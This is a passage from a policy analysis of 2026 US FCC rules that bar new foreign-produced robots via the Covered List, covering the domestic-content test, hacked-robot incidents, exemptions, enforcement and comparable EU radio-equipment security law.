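- medical devices under federal drug and device law, including surgical robots and powered wheelchairs;
- fixed robots, such as the arms that weld car bodies.

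Most of these exclusions make sense where another regime already covers the machine. The exclusion for fixed robots is harder to reconcile with the government's stated fears, because an arm bolted to a factory floor can carry the same cameras, network connection and control program as an arm on wheels. This exclusion probably has more to do with the many American factories that rely on Japanese and European arms.

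### When a robot made in Ohio counts as foreign

For robots, the government borrowed a test from federal purchasing law instead of reusing its broad definition of a foreign router. A robot is "foreign-produced" unless it qualifies as a "domestic end product" under section 25.101(a) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (48 CFR 25.101(a)), which implements the Buy American statute. Under that section, *25.101 General*, the maker must manufacture the product in the United States, and domestic components must account for more than 65% of the cost of all its components. The share rises to 75% for items delivered from 2029.

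Take the 30 kg household humanoid described earlier, and suppose its maker assembles it in Ohio. The figures below are invented.

| Component | Cost | Where it is made |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer and circuit boards | $2,200 | United States |
| Frame and covers | $1,500 | United States |
| Battery pack | $1,300 | United States |
| Hands | $1,200 | United States |
| Motors and gearboxes | $2,700 | Abroad |
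| Cameras and depth sensors | $700 | Abroad |
| Wiring | $400 | Abroad |
| All components | $10,000 | $6,200 from the United States |

The domestic share is 62%, so this Ohio robot counts as foreign and cannot get an FCC authorization without an exemption. If the maker buys the wiring from an American supplier at the same price, the domestic total rises to $6,600, or 66%, and the entry no longer covers the robot, even though its cameras, software and behaviour are the same.

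In 2029 the maker would need more than $7,500 of American components. Switching the cameras as well would bring the total only to $7,300, so the maker would have to find American motors or gearboxes. K&L Gates, citing the FCC's published answers, puts the 2029 threshold at 70%, while Sidley and Steptoe put it at 75%. The regulation sets it at 75%, and the determination defines "foreign-produced" by reference to the regulation, so 75% is the figure to plan for. It is less clear how a threshold based on the year of delivery applies when the FCC approves each model only once. A robot approved at 66% in 2028 might well stay on sale in 2029, but a new model would have to meet the higher threshold.

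A bigger uncertainty is whether the 65% test applies to ordinary consumer goods. Under the regulation, the government has waived the test when it buys commercial off-the-shelf items, and Morrison Foerster accordingly lists off-the-shelf products among those that count as domestic. If the waiver carries over to the Covered List, a mass-market robot vacuum assembled in the United States could pass with mostly Chinese parts. The waiver appears in the section that the determination cites, which gives this reading some support. But the waiver applies to "acquisitions", and the FCC isn't buying anything when it authorizes a robot. K&L Gates also reports that the agency's published answers apply the 65% threshold without mentioning an exception. A cautious company would apply the test to its parts, and the review site Vacuum Wars likewise warns robot vacuum makers that assembly in the United States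 may not be enough.

The test counts parts from allied countries as foreign, Sidley notes, although the Pentagon's own purchasing rules give credit for them. It also counts parts of unknown origin as foreign, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). But section 25.101(a) sets no separate test for what goes into each component, so a circuit board made in Texas may count fully as domestic even if its chips come from Taiwan. And unlike the drone entry, the robot entry does not list components separately, so a company may still import a foreign motor or battery on its own.

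The test also doesn't depend on where engineers designed the robot or wrote its software. A Chinese-owned company could build a robot in Ohio from 66% American parts and install control software written in Hangzhou, and this entry wouldn't cover it, though it would cover a robot that an American company assembled in Mexico. This is strange for a rule based largely on the fear of remote control, since whoever writes a robot's updates has far more opportunity to misuse it than whoever makes its frame.

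### AI weights appear in the definition, but nobody tests them

The government has not begun to regulate the AI in robots through the FCC, although the determination opens by citing the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which calls robotics a next-generation technology essential to national security, and names model weights in its definition. The weights help to establish that a machine is the kind of robot the entry covers. Whether the ban applies to that robot then depends only on where the maker built it and what its parts cost.

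The entry doesn't require any official or certifier to run the robot, inspect its model weights, or find out how often it drops things or walks into people. Two robots with identical weights can get opposite results if their wiring comes from different countries. A domestic maker can also replace all of its robot's weights after approval without making the robot count as foreign.

The drafters probably mentioned weights to close a loophole. Without those words, a company might argue that a robot steered by a neural network on a distant server contains no controlling software. The phrase "running either locally or remotely" fits that explanation. It also shows how easily the rule could change. A later determination could define a foreign robot by who trained its model or who can update it, much as the Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles restricts software with links to China or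 Russia. The FCC would then regulate the AI itself more directly, but still only on the basis of its origin.

Sidley calls the listing the most consequential measure yet aimed at the hardware layer of AI, and notes that federal policy has otherwise moved toward deregulating models. That description is fair if "hardware layer" is taken literally. The listing can keep a capable foreign robot out of the country, which is more than most AI policies can do to any product, but it adds no requirements for American robots.

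In practice, the applicant checks its own device and signs a statement that it is not on the Covered List. This meant looking for a company's name when the device was a Huawei base station, but for a robot, as Sidley points out, it now means calculating component costs and certifying the result. The private certifiers who review these statements are experts in radio measurement, and that work does not prepare them to audit a bill of materials.

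### The hacked robots behind the determination

The determination cites actual security failures, which K&L Gates summarises. In early 2026 someone discovered a flaw in the drone maker DJI's Romo robot vacuums that gave remote access to thousands of them worldwide, reportedly as many as 7,000. An intruder could watch live camera footage, listen through microphones and download detailed maps of people's homes.

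A second case, from September 2025, affected robots from Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid and four-legged robots, according to public reports. An attacker could take over one robot and use it to scan for others nearby, so an attack might spread through a whole fleet. The oldest case, from April 2025, is a report of a possible backdoor (a hidden means of access) in foreign-made four-legged robots. The backdoor may have been in the robots when they left the factory, and it gave whoever used it the camera feed and full control.

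These incidents are strong evidence that robots need better security, since a hacked vacuum can film a bedroom and a hacked humanoid can also move through it. They are much weaker evidence that the place of manufacture is the problem. Building the robots in the United States would not have fixed the access-control failure that let strangers into thousands of vacuums, or prevented the September exploit. American companies have also shipped insecure devices, including most of the routers that Volt Typhoon hijacked.

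The April report comes closest to supporting the government's theory, because a foreign state that wanted access to American buildings might well ask a manufacturer to install a backdoor. But the determination describes the backdoor only as potentially pre-installed, and engineers sometimes leave remote-support tools in products by mistake. The report shows that someone could have controlled the robots, but not that the maker intended this or that a government asked for it.

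The drone determination also raised the fear that a government could compel a company to misuse its products, which is a better reason to treat Chinese makers differently. But these incidents involved two Chinese companies, DJI and Unitree, and give no reason to think that a lawn mower from Sweden or a warehouse robot from Japan is less secure than an American one.

The ban also lets any affected model that already had an FCC authorization stay on sale with its flaws, but it keeps out new foreign models, even well-secured ones, unless they get an exemption. A rule aimed at the flaws would instead require every maker to protect its accounts, fix known vulnerabilities and let an outsider test the result.

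### What a foreign maker must promise

The main way around the ban is Conditional Approval. For robots, the Department of War decides alone, without the Department of Homeland Security. Robots also have no equivalent of the Pentagon's list of cleared drones, which exempts whole groups of models at once.

Steptoe lists what an application must contain. The applicant has to disclose:

- its ownership, including everyone with at least 5% of the equity, and the nationality and residence of its directors and executives;
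- any foreign government ownership, influence, financing or material support;
- a detailed bill of materials, with the country of origin of the components, the design and the software;
- who owns the intellectual property and who is responsible for software updates;
- the suppliers it could not easily replace, and what it would do if they became unavailable;
- why it does not already make the robot in the United States.

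It must then submit a dated plan for moving production there. Sidley notes that this requirement goes further than the one for routers. The applicant has to state how many people it will hire, how many square feet of factory it will add and how much it will invest. A company officer certifies the application, and the company reports its progress against the plan every quarter. If the company breaks its commitments, the department can end the approval and bar it from applying again. The department's decisions are final.

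Some of these questions bear directly on security. It is useful to know who can push an update to a robot, for example, and the ordinary FCC file does not include this. But the application does not require a penetration test, a record of past incidents or any measurement of how the robot behaves around people. Under the guidance, the department will "ultimately judge whether the robot producer poses unacceptable risks", so it assesses the company rather than the robot. The promise to build a factory also matters, as it does for routers. K&L Gates notes that the determination presents the process as help for producers "while they work to onshore manufacturing".

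The department must receive applications by 1 January 2028, and a maker that misses that date can no longer seek individual approval. A start-up that designs its first robot in 2028 and builds it in South Korea would have no way to apply, however secure the product, unless the government changes the rules. Router approvals last up to 18 months, but the robot guidance sets no term, so a robot maker that applies in time and is approved may be better off than a router company.

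One department can change the scope of a national ban within weeks. On 20 August, three weeks after the original listing, the FCC narrowed the entry for power inverters because the Department of War had sent a second determination. According to Crowell & Moring, inverters that qualify for a federal manufacturing tax credit no longer count as foreign. The definition of a robot stayed the same.

### Why approved robots needed a waiver for security patches

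Models approved before 28 July may stay on sale, but the listing almost made it illegal to update them because of how two FCC rules interacted.

The first rule lets manufacturers make certain "permissive changes" to an approved device without a new authorization. Class I changes, which can include security patches, do not degrade the characteristics the manufacturer reported and generally need no filing. For Class II changes, the manufacturer must submit test results and wait for the FCC to accept them before selling the modified version.

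The second rule, which the FCC adopted in October 2025, excluded Covered List equipment from this procedure from December. When the list held mainly named companies such as Huawei, the rule mainly stopped those companies from modifying old products that the agency would no longer approve. The list then grew to cover whole categories, and from 28 July 2026 it included every foreign-produced robot in the category, even models approved years before. Their makers could go on selling them but could not change them, even to fix a vulnerability, so a rule meant to protect Americans from hacked devices would have left known flaws in robots in their homes.

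The FCC's engineering office waived the prohibition on the same day. *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows approved robots to receive software and firmware updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers" until at least 1 January 2029. Drone owners had waited about a month for a similar waiver. In May 2026 the office extended the drone and router waivers to the same date, so listed routers can now get updates beyond the original limit of March 2027.

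The waiver covers all updates that keep a device working, such as patches and changes for compatibility with new operating systems. An update that stops a humanoid from losing its balance should qualify. An update that enables it to carry pans of boiling water is more doubtful, because it adds a function and may create a hazard. The legality of an update therefore depends partly on whether it protects consumers, but the FCC gave no test or procedure for deciding this. Since Class I changes need no filing, the maker will normally decide for itself.

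Makers still need a separate waiver to change a robot's hardware. If the supplier of a robot's camera goes out of business, the maker may be unable to fit a replacement, even a safer one. In October 2026, the FCC granted the first waiver for hardware changes to an approved robot, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*.

### Unitree, researchers and the GUARD Act

The entry names no company or country, but Morrison Foerster writes that observers widely understand it to target technology from China.

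Unitree has the most to lose from the ban. SecurityWeek, citing the research firm Omdia, reports that companies shipped about 15,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025. The Chinese companies Unitree and AGIBOT each shipped more than 5,000, while the American companies Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer. Unitree can keep selling any models that the FCC has already authorized, but the market is so young that a company that cannot introduce new models will soon fall behind.

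Unitree looks unlikely to get an exemption. In May 2025 every member of the House Select Committee on China signed a letter about the company, according to the committee's *Trojan Horse Tech* (2025). The committee accused Unitree of ties to institutions linked to China's military, and asked the secretaries of defense and commerce and the FCC's chairman to examine Chinese robot makers. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, warned that Unitree's robots were already in American prisons and Army operations. One of the departments the committee contacted now decides alone whether Unitree may sell new models.

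SecurityWeek reports that China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security to suppress Chinese companies and promised to take "all measures necessary" to defend their interests.

Demaitre (2026), in *MassRobotics shares member survey results around FCC restrictions*, reports that respondents to a survey by MassRobotics, a robotics hub in Boston, split evenly between favourable and unfavourable views of the ban. The ban protects American manufacturers from cheaper competitors, but laboratories that want a humanoid to experiment on have few American models to choose from. A further FCC proposal would hurt these laboratories more. K&L Gates reports that it would cut from 4,000 to 40 the number of foreign-produced robots that a company may import for research and development without authorization.

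The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the government has acted before foreign robots become as embedded in homes and factories as foreign equipment became in telephone networks. That is a good reason to act early, given how much it cost to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. The foundation also expects a "protected commercial market" in which American companies can build secure and affordable robots. Protection may well help them grow, but it does nothing to make their robots secure, and it removes some of the competition that keeps prices down.

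Congress had been working on a narrower measure. The Washington Times (2026) reported that on 3 June 2026 Moolenaar and fellow Republican Jay Obernolte joined Democrat Jennifer McClellan in introducing the Guarding the U.S. Against Adversarial Robotics Dominance Act, or GUARD Act. The bill covers humanoid and four-legged robots from China and other foreign adversaries. The U.S. House of Representatives' *GUARD Act* (2026) would give security agencies a year to decide whether the robots pose an unacceptable risk. If they reached no decision, the robots would go on the Covered List anyway, as in the law Congress wrote for DJI and Autel.

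A House subcommittee held a hearing on the bill on 22 July. Robbins (2026), testifying for AUVSI, a trade association for makers of drones and other uncrewed vehicles, urged Congress to pass it. He also asked for a national robotics commission and investment in supplies such as rare-earth magnets, which electric motors need. Six days later the FCC listed robots from every foreign country. Section 163 of the House's annual defense bill, H.R. 8800, separately targets humanoid robots from foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Trade Watch (2026).

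The GUARD Act would still matter if it passed, because the legal basis for the robot entry is as weak as the one for routers. No statute names robots, and a court might doubt that a lawn mower is communications equipment. The bill defines the machines it covers as "robotics communications equipment", which would largely settle that question for Chinese humanoids. For a Swedish lawn mower, the FCC would still have to rely on the Secure Networks Act.

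## How the FCC enforces its equipment rules

The FCC may find out only by luck that an applicant falsely declared its device is not on the Covered List. *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), an FCC order that tightened the equipment rules in July, describes such a case. Odyssey Robot got authorizations for drones by claiming, falsely according to the FCC, that it made them in the United States. The company had named an American assembler in its file, though no rule required it to, and the assembler says it never built the drones. Without that name, the FCC's engineers would not have discovered the problem. On 21 July the agency ordered Odyssey to show why it should keep its authorizations.

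### Laboratories and certifiers

Private laboratories do most of the testing for certification, but the FCC also has its own laboratory in Columbia, Maryland. Its engineers evaluate devices for interference and check that they follow the technical rules (Trusty, 2026, *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*).

Much of the private testing took place in China, and in 2025 the FCC adopted rules against laboratories owned by foreign adversaries. The rules make it harder for a hostile government to influence a test report. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies approves of the agency's efforts to remove "bad labs" and wants to expand testing capacity through new funding for laboratories and closer coordination with those in allied countries.

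The FCC seems unsure how many products its newer listings affect. In July it proposed requiring certification for every drone and router, and asked the public whether this would mean 10,000 products a year, 100,000 or some other number. It knows even less about self-declared devices because no central register of them exists, though it has proposed creating one.

Certifiers can also approve some products without new tests. A company may put its own brand on a certified device and get a separate FCC ID, the number that identifies an approved model, as long as the two products are "electrically identical". In February 2024 security researchers disclosed that hackers could watch the video from doorbell cameras sold under the Eken brand. Within weeks a company called Converge Beauty got new FCC IDs for identical doorbells with a filing that Eken employees had signed. The FCC later proposed fining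 Eken about $730,000 for false statements about its legal agent in the United States, not for the cameras' security flaws.

### Three million deleted listings

The FCC estimates that more than 70% of consumer electronics sales are now online, so its largest enforcement campaign, Operation Clean Carts, concentrates on online marketplaces. Reuters' *Major US online retailers remove listings for millions of prohibited Chinese electronics* (2025) reported the campaign's first results in October. The removed products included security cameras and phones from companies such as Huawei and ZTE, and some were unauthorized devices that were not on the Covered List.

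The FCC's *Chairman Carr Announces Six Months of Operation Clean Carts Success* (2026) reports a total of more than 3 million listings removed or blocked. The agency argues that the number of devices kept off the market is probably higher, since one listing can lead to many sales. But some listings may be duplicates or may never have led to a sale, and the total doesn't show how many banned devices Americans still buy. The FCC also says that sellers return by misspelling brand names, altering pictures and placing devices in unrelated categories, and that marketplaces now use machine learning to find them.

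The marketplaces did this voluntarily. Under the July order, a marketplace is legally responsible for an unauthorized device if it lists the device and handles storage, packaging, billing or similar services, even when another seller owns the goods. The marketplace must also show the correct FCC ID on the product page, with exceptions for small sellers, used devices and some existing listings.

Retail groups objected that they could not reliably check millions of products. The FCC replied that they had just removed 3 million listings. This reply is only partly convincing, because finding a banned brand is easier than proving that an ID belongs to the product in the photograph. The FCC accepts that its database needs improvement and that its website limits the bulk searches marketplaces need to verify products. It also says that marketplaces block the automated searches it needs to find illegal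 products.

### Fines and withdrawn approvals

In July 2026 the FCC proposed to fine eight companies $25,000 each, or $200,000 in total, for failing to answer its letters, according to *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Pillsbury. The companies make drones or drone parts abroad. The agency had written to them between March and May to ask about public reports suggesting that each had sold exact hardware copies of listed equipment, and that one might also have used the same code or communications protocols.

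The base fine for ignoring an FCC letter is $4,000. For a continuing violation, the law allows up to $25,132 a day, capped at $188,491 for a single failure to act. The FCC called the companies' failure to respond egregious and intentional, but proposed roughly one day's penalty. In August it proposed a further fine of nearly $200,000 against two companies on the Covered List, according to a headline reproduced in Modern Action's *FCC Proposes Nearly $200,000 Fine Against Two Covered List Entities* (2026).

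These sums are tiny compared with the market. DJI expects to lose $700 million in 2026 from its withdrawn authorizations, 3,500 times the eight July fines combined. The FCC estimates that an average online marketplace will spend about $191,000 to adapt its systems to the new rules, nearly as much as all eight drone companies together would pay.

Foreign companies may not pay the fines. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies points out that many offenders are effectively beyond the FCC's jurisdiction, which weakens the deterrent. Losing access to American buyers is a much stronger threat, and the FCC has used it. A week after proposing fines against eight companies, it moved to stop further imports and sales of their previously authorized equipment.

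The FCC has sometimes withdrawn approvals with little publicity. In January 2026 it revoked some of DJI's and Autel's recent authorizations, but by late March it had still not announced which ones, according to *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup*. A retailer that relied on public notices would not have known which models to stop selling.

The June 2026 order against older listed equipment was at least public, and it affects far more businesses. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026) ended the import and sale of listed models that the agency had approved before the 2022 ban. For Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera, the order applies only to sales for certain purposes, such as policing and the security of government buildings.

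Critical infrastructure is another of those purposes, but the FCC had to suspend that part because in 2024 a court struck down its definition of the term. In July the FCC adopted a new definition, which covers systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. It leaves out the words "connected to", which the court had objected to. The suspension ends when the new definition takes effect.

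Dealers told the FCC what the order could cost them. One held $28,000 of Hikvision inventory and earned all its revenue from the brand. Another held $500,000, which is 20 times the fine for a drone maker that ignored a national security inquiry. Some of that larger inventory should still be saleable, since the order doesn't restrict other uses of Hikvision cameras. The FCC replied that the security risk outweighed lost sales and that a longer transition would encourage importers to flood the market. The risk may justify the order, but part of the order's cost falls on small American businesses that bought the cameras legally.

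### Chips from listed companies

Since 13 October 2026, a single part has been able to keep a device off the market under the July order's rule on "logic-bearing hardware components". The main part of the definition covers physical components that use digital techniques and generate timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses per second. Almost any modern processor meets it. In a robot, the circuit board that controls a motor and the battery management system would probably count, but a bare motor or a plain battery cell would not.

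If a device contains a component made by a company on the Covered List, the FCC refuses the device whenever it would have refused it had that company made the whole device. This applies no matter who assembled the device or where.

Suppose the humanoid from Ohio contains a processor from HiSilicon, a subsidiary of Huawei. The Covered List entry for Huawei bans its "telecommunications equipment", so the FCC would have to decide whether a humanoid built by Huawei counts as that. If it does, the Ohio robot could not get an authorization, even with 66% American parts.

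The rule covers only companies on the list. The FCC declined to extend it to every supplier under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction because the record lacked evidence to support doing so. The rule therefore allows a processor from an unlisted Chinese company.

The FCC mainly argues that a malicious chip can work beneath the operating system, where antivirus software can't detect it and a patch may not remove it. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, objected that the definition was too vague and that many chips have nothing to do with routing users' data. The FCC answered that hidden logic in an encryption chip could lie dormant for years. This risk is a good reason to worry about hardware from a hostile supplier, but it applies equally to suppliers not yet listed.

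The FCC also left out software and firmware, partly because it would find a ban on them hard to enforce. A robot could run a control program from a listed company and still satisfy the component rule if its chips came from elsewhere. This is a large gap for embodied AI because software determines how the machine moves. The Covered List does include Kaspersky's antivirus software, which the Foundation for Defense of Democracies calls the FCC's only successful listing of a software product.

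About a week after the rule took effect, the FCC barred two products from sale because they contained HiSilicon components. The agency did not publicly name the products, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*, which notes that HiSilicon chips are common in home security cameras and dashcams. Wiley warns in its *Covered List Roundup* that manufacturers have no central list of the companies whose components trigger the ban. The FCC (2026) names some subsidiaries and affiliates of listed companies but says its list is incomplete, so a manufacturer may have to investigate who owns each of its chip suppliers.

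### Proposals for closer checks

Alongside the July order, the FCC proposed further changes, several of which would have exposed a case like Odyssey's sooner. Comments were due by 8 September and replies by 21 September, according to Nelson Mullins' *FCC Download* (2026).

The most ambitious proposal would require every applicant for certification to submit hardware and software bills of materials showing who made each component, where, and what share of the component value came from each country. Applicants would have to report changes within 30 days. A certifier could use the documents to check a robot maker's calculation for the 65% domestic-content test. The FCC roughly estimates that the requirement would cost under $5,000 for each existing software program and up to $10,000 for each hardware product, and that about half of the equipment already meets it. The agency asked for better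 evidence on these figures. The US Food and Drug Administration already requires a software bill of materials for connected medical devices.

The FCC would also require full certification for every device in a listed category, including American-made ones. It asks whether to apply this requirement to categories added later and whether to exempt trusted manufacturers. For drones and routers, the change would end self-declaration and require a product to undergo its own review even if it contains an approved radio module.

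The proposal would lower the limit on research imports from 4,000 units of a model to 40, but a laboratory could import more with written approval from the head of the FCC's engineering office. Forty humanoids are enough for most university groups, but a company that wants to train a fleet of several hundred would need that approval.

The FCC also asked who "produces" a device, which could matter more for AI than its other questions. Telit Cinterion, which sells radio modules, wants the FCC to count any company that signs a device's firmware, controls its updates or holds its cryptographic keys as a producer. Eagle Electronics, an American module maker, wants an exception for foreign designs when an American company has exclusive control of the firmware and updates. Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer, but they are right to focus on updates, which the domestic-content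 test for robots does not consider.

### Who has received exemptions

The FCC and the Department of War have granted exemptions quickly. The table lists some of the main decisions and how long after each category's listing they were made.

| Category | Who or what benefited | Terms | Time after listing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drones | Products on the Pentagon's cleared list, and those that meet the Buy American test | Exempt until January 2027, later extended to January 2028 | 16 days |
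| Drones | Specific products from SiFly, Mobilicom, ScoutDI and Verge | Conditional Approval, initially until 31 December 2026 | 86 days |
| Routers | Netgear and Adtran | Conditional Approval for a limited period | 22 days |
| Routers | Amazon and Eero | Conditional Approval for a limited period | 30 days |
| Routers | AT&T | One-year waiver for limited hardware changes to approved models | 53 days |
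| Routers | NCTA, the cable industry's association, and the manufacturer Sercomm | One-year waiver for limited hardware changes to approved models | 78 days |
| Inverters | Models eligible for a US manufacturing tax credit, and models that don't feed the electricity grid | Removed from the listing | 23 days |
| Robots | Intel, for foreign-made factory robots | Waiver for hardware changes to an approved product | About 12 weeks |

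The Intel waiver of October 2026 is narrower than a Conditional Approval. It allows hardware changes to a robot the FCC had already authorized, but it does not let a new foreign model onto the market. Wiley expects the FCC to consider more such waivers while it works on permanent rules for older products. The FCC has proposed making the software waivers permanent and has also asked about basic hardware changes. A general rule would be fairer than individual waivers, because a small robot maker may not have the lawyers to request a waiver.

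The FCC said it granted the router waivers to let companies replace scarce parts and keep broadband equipment available. That reason makes sense, but the waivers also show that the listing created a problem the FCC then had to solve company by company.

### The inverter tax credit

A power inverter converts direct current, for example from solar panels, into the alternating current that homes and the grid use. The government listed foreign-produced inverters as an unacceptable security risk. Three weeks later, the Department of War told the FCC in its second determination that models eligible for the Advanced Manufacturing Tax Credit did not pose that risk.

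The department based its argument on the tax credit, which Congress offers for domestic production but refuses for components made with material assistance from a "prohibited foreign entity". It argued that by making certain inverters eligible, Congress and President Trump had decided that those inverters should count as domestic, so they were no longer "foreign-produced" and should come off the list. The main beneficiaries are probably companies that make inverters in the United States but use too many foreign parts to pass the 65% test.

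The limit on foreign assistance has some connection to security. But eligibility for a tax credit is weak evidence that a hacker can't switch off an inverter, and the determination cites no test of the exempted models. The government would have been more honest if it had said it wanted to protect investment in American factories.

The same determination contains a much better argument for another exemption. The department exempted inverters that can't connect to the grid, because an attack on one would have only local effects. It also added inverters that connect by Ethernet to the list, since an attacker can use a cable as well as Wi-Fi. An engineer can examine and dispute this reasoning about how an attack could cause harm, whereas the inference from a tax credit to an absence of risk offers no technical reasoning to assess.

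### Favouritism and industrial policy

Because departments can exempt products, companies have a reason to compete for their favour. This concern fits Goel and colleagues' description of the Covered List as industrial policy. In the aviation and implant cases discussed later, certifiers depended on the makers they checked, but here the greater risk lies with the departments that grant exemptions.

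The record partly supports this concern. Netgear and Amazon got router approvals within about a month, but the first drone makers waited almost three months. Wiley reports that, in those first drone cases, the FCC published neither the applications nor any promises by the companies to move production to the United States. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials approved a product because it was secure, because its maker promised to move production, or because its maker had good connections.

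None of this proves favouritism. Large American companies could probably prepare better applications, and officials may have worked faster on routers after learning from their reviews of drones. The first drone approvals also went to companies far less prominent than Amazon. The inverter exemption, though flawed, applies to any product that qualifies, and the government published its reasons.

Carr presents enforcement as a matter of security. In a statement the FCC published about Operation Clean Carts, he accused China's Communist Party of trying to put "insecure gear into Americans' homes and businesses". Security concerns explain the action against Huawei and Hikvision well enough, but not why one American brand should receive an exemption before another.

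The administration's broader answer is that dependence on foreign factories is itself a security risk. The FCC's July order quotes the president's National Security Strategy, under which the country must "never be dependent on any outside power for core components". On this view, asking a company to build an American factory is a security measure, and the charge of industrial policy is much weaker.

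But the argument is so broad that it could justify almost any exemption or refusal, which makes secrecy harder to defend. The departments could publish each company's production commitments, the reasons for approval and any security tests, leaving out trade secrets and classified material. They could also report how many applications they reject and how long each one takes. Competitors and members of Congress could then compare similar cases, and honest officials could more easily answer accusations of favouritism.

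## European radio-equipment law and the security of connected devices

Since 1 August 2025, makers of internet-connected radio devices have had to build in protection against cyberattacks before selling them in the EU. The European Commission imposed this requirement without a new statute, by activating three unused clauses of the Radio Equipment Directive, a 2014 law that until then had dealt mainly with interference and basic product safety. The duties are the same wherever a company builds its products, unlike those under the FCC's entry for robots.

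### How the Commission activated the security duties

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/53/EU* (2014) covers electrical and electronic products that intentionally send or receive radio waves to communicate or to determine an object's position or speed. This includes robots with Wi-Fi and robots that use radio only for radar navigation. These products must protect health, safety and property, avoid electromagnetic disturbance, and use the radio spectrum efficiently.

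Article 3(3) lists nine further requirements, lettered (a) to (i). Each binds makers only after the Commission adopts a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, specifying which categories of equipment must meet it. A delegated act enters into force unless Parliament or the Council of member states objects within two months.

In October 2021 the Commission used this power to activate points (d), (e) and (f), which protect networks, protect personal data and guard against fraud. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30* (2022) cites attackers who flood networks with traffic, default passwords that expose a device's settings, and devices that record children. It exempts medical devices from all three duties. Cars and aircraft are exempt only from the duties on data and fraud, because other EU laws already address those risks.

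The directive does not distinguish between a product's radio and non-radio functions, so the regulation's security requirements apply to the whole product. If a household humanoid has a Wi-Fi chip, its cameras, microphones and main computer must comply too. In the United States, the question of whether radio rules cover non-radio parts limits the FCC's reach over robots.

The duties were due to start in August 2024. The Commission postponed them by a year to allow time for harmonised standards, according to the IoT Security Foundation's *European Union Radio Equipment Directive EU RED Executive Brief* (2025).

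### What the EN 18031 standards ask of a device

The standards, called EN 18031, have three parts, one for each duty. They cover matters such as who can access a device, how it checks a user's identity, and how it verifies that an update is genuine.

A maker that follows the EN 18031 standards in full may declare compliance itself. Otherwise, a notified body must examine the design or approve the maker's quality system. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) accepted the standards with restrictions because it considered some of their options too weak. The Commission's *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024* explains when those restrictions require a maker to use a notified body.

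| Duty | Devices covered | Standard | When a notified body must check, even if the maker follows the standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protect networks | Internet-connected radio devices | EN 18031-1 | Users may choose to have no password |
| Protect personal data | Internet-connected devices, toys, childcare devices and wearables that process personal, traffic or location data | EN 18031-2 | Users may choose to have no password, or a toy or childcare device lacks parental control |
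| Protect against fraud | Internet-connected devices that let users transfer money or virtual currency | EN 18031-3 | Users may choose to have no password, or the standard's criteria for secure updates apply |

Suppose the household humanoid always requires a password and otherwise follows the standards. Its maker can then declare, without any outside check, that it protects networks and personal data. If an update lets new units order and pay for groceries, the duty to prevent fraud also applies. The Commission considers none of the standard's methods for securing updates sufficient on its own where money is involved, so a notified body must assess those units.

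Under this directive, a robot's ability to spend even €20 brings in an outside examiner. For the basic health and safety requirement, the maker may always assess the product itself, whether or not it follows a standard, even if the robot can carry boiling water past a child.

The notified bodies could also become a bottleneck. When the Commission issued its guidance, only 24 were qualified to assess cybersecurity under the directive.

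The EN 18031 standards can protect a robot's AI from tampering, because an intruder who wants to replace the weights in its control program would have to get past the access controls and update checks. But the standards treat the weights as software to be protected, so a manufacturer can meet them without showing that the robot moves safely.

### The clause on loading software

Point (i) of Article 3(3), which the Commission has never activated, comes closer to regulating what software does. It would require a device to accept software only if someone has shown that the device and the software comply together.

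The idea came from radios whose frequency and power depend on software. In an older explainer, the European Commission warned that new software could make a device transmit on forbidden frequencies, turn off its fans, or change its purpose completely. In April 2025 the Commission asked for evidence on activating point (i), Article 4, or both. Under Article 4, companies would have to tell the authorities which combinations of hardware and software they had assessed. The Commission expected to adopt a regulation by mid-2026, according to *EC Call for Evidence* (2026), a response from IARU Region 1, an association of radio amateurs. The association opposed activation because its members experiment with their equipment and already need licences to transmit.

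The longest campaign against point (i) came from the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which defends people's right to use, study and change software. The FSFE's *EU Radio Lockdown Directive* sets out its objections:

- Manufacturers would decide which software people could run on devices they own, and they have little reason to approve a competitor's.
- Some widely used free-software licences conflict with such a lock, according to a legal study by Till Jaeger, so manufacturers could end up infringing copyright.
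- Small companies could not afford to certify every version of every free operating system.
- Owners could no longer install maintained software on a device after its manufacturer stopped updating it.

The last objection is serious, because a lock would have prevented owners of the outdated routers that Volt Typhoon hijacked from installing safer software. Industry also objected. The German technology association Bitkom argued in *On the Call for Evidence* (2025) that manufacturers already had to keep updates compliant, and asked for stronger market surveillance instead.

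The Commission abandoned the plan in January 2026, according to the FSFE's *Victory after a decade preventing Radio Lockdown* (2026). A month earlier, a study for the Commission had concluded that the risks "remain theoretical" and recommended voluntary guidance. But point (i) is still in the directive, so a later Commission could revive the plan.

Activation could have affected robots greatly. Compliance includes the health and safety requirement, so if the Commission had named robots as a category, robots might have had to reject any control program not assessed for safety. That would have blocked dangerous programs from intruders and careless owners. It would have restricted the maker's own monthly updates less, because the maker could have assessed and approved those itself where suitable standards existed. The requirement might not have applied at all to changes in a robot that learns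 in the home, since nobody loads new software when a neural network adjusts its own weights.

Article 4 looks more useful for this purpose. Manufacturers already have to record the software versions that affect compliance, but they keep this record in their own files, and authorities have to request it. Under Article 4, manufacturers would have to supply information on each combination of radio equipment and software they had assessed, and keep it current. An inspector investigating an accident could then see whether the manufacturer had assessed the control program the robot was running, and owners could still install their own software.

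### The iPhone 12 order

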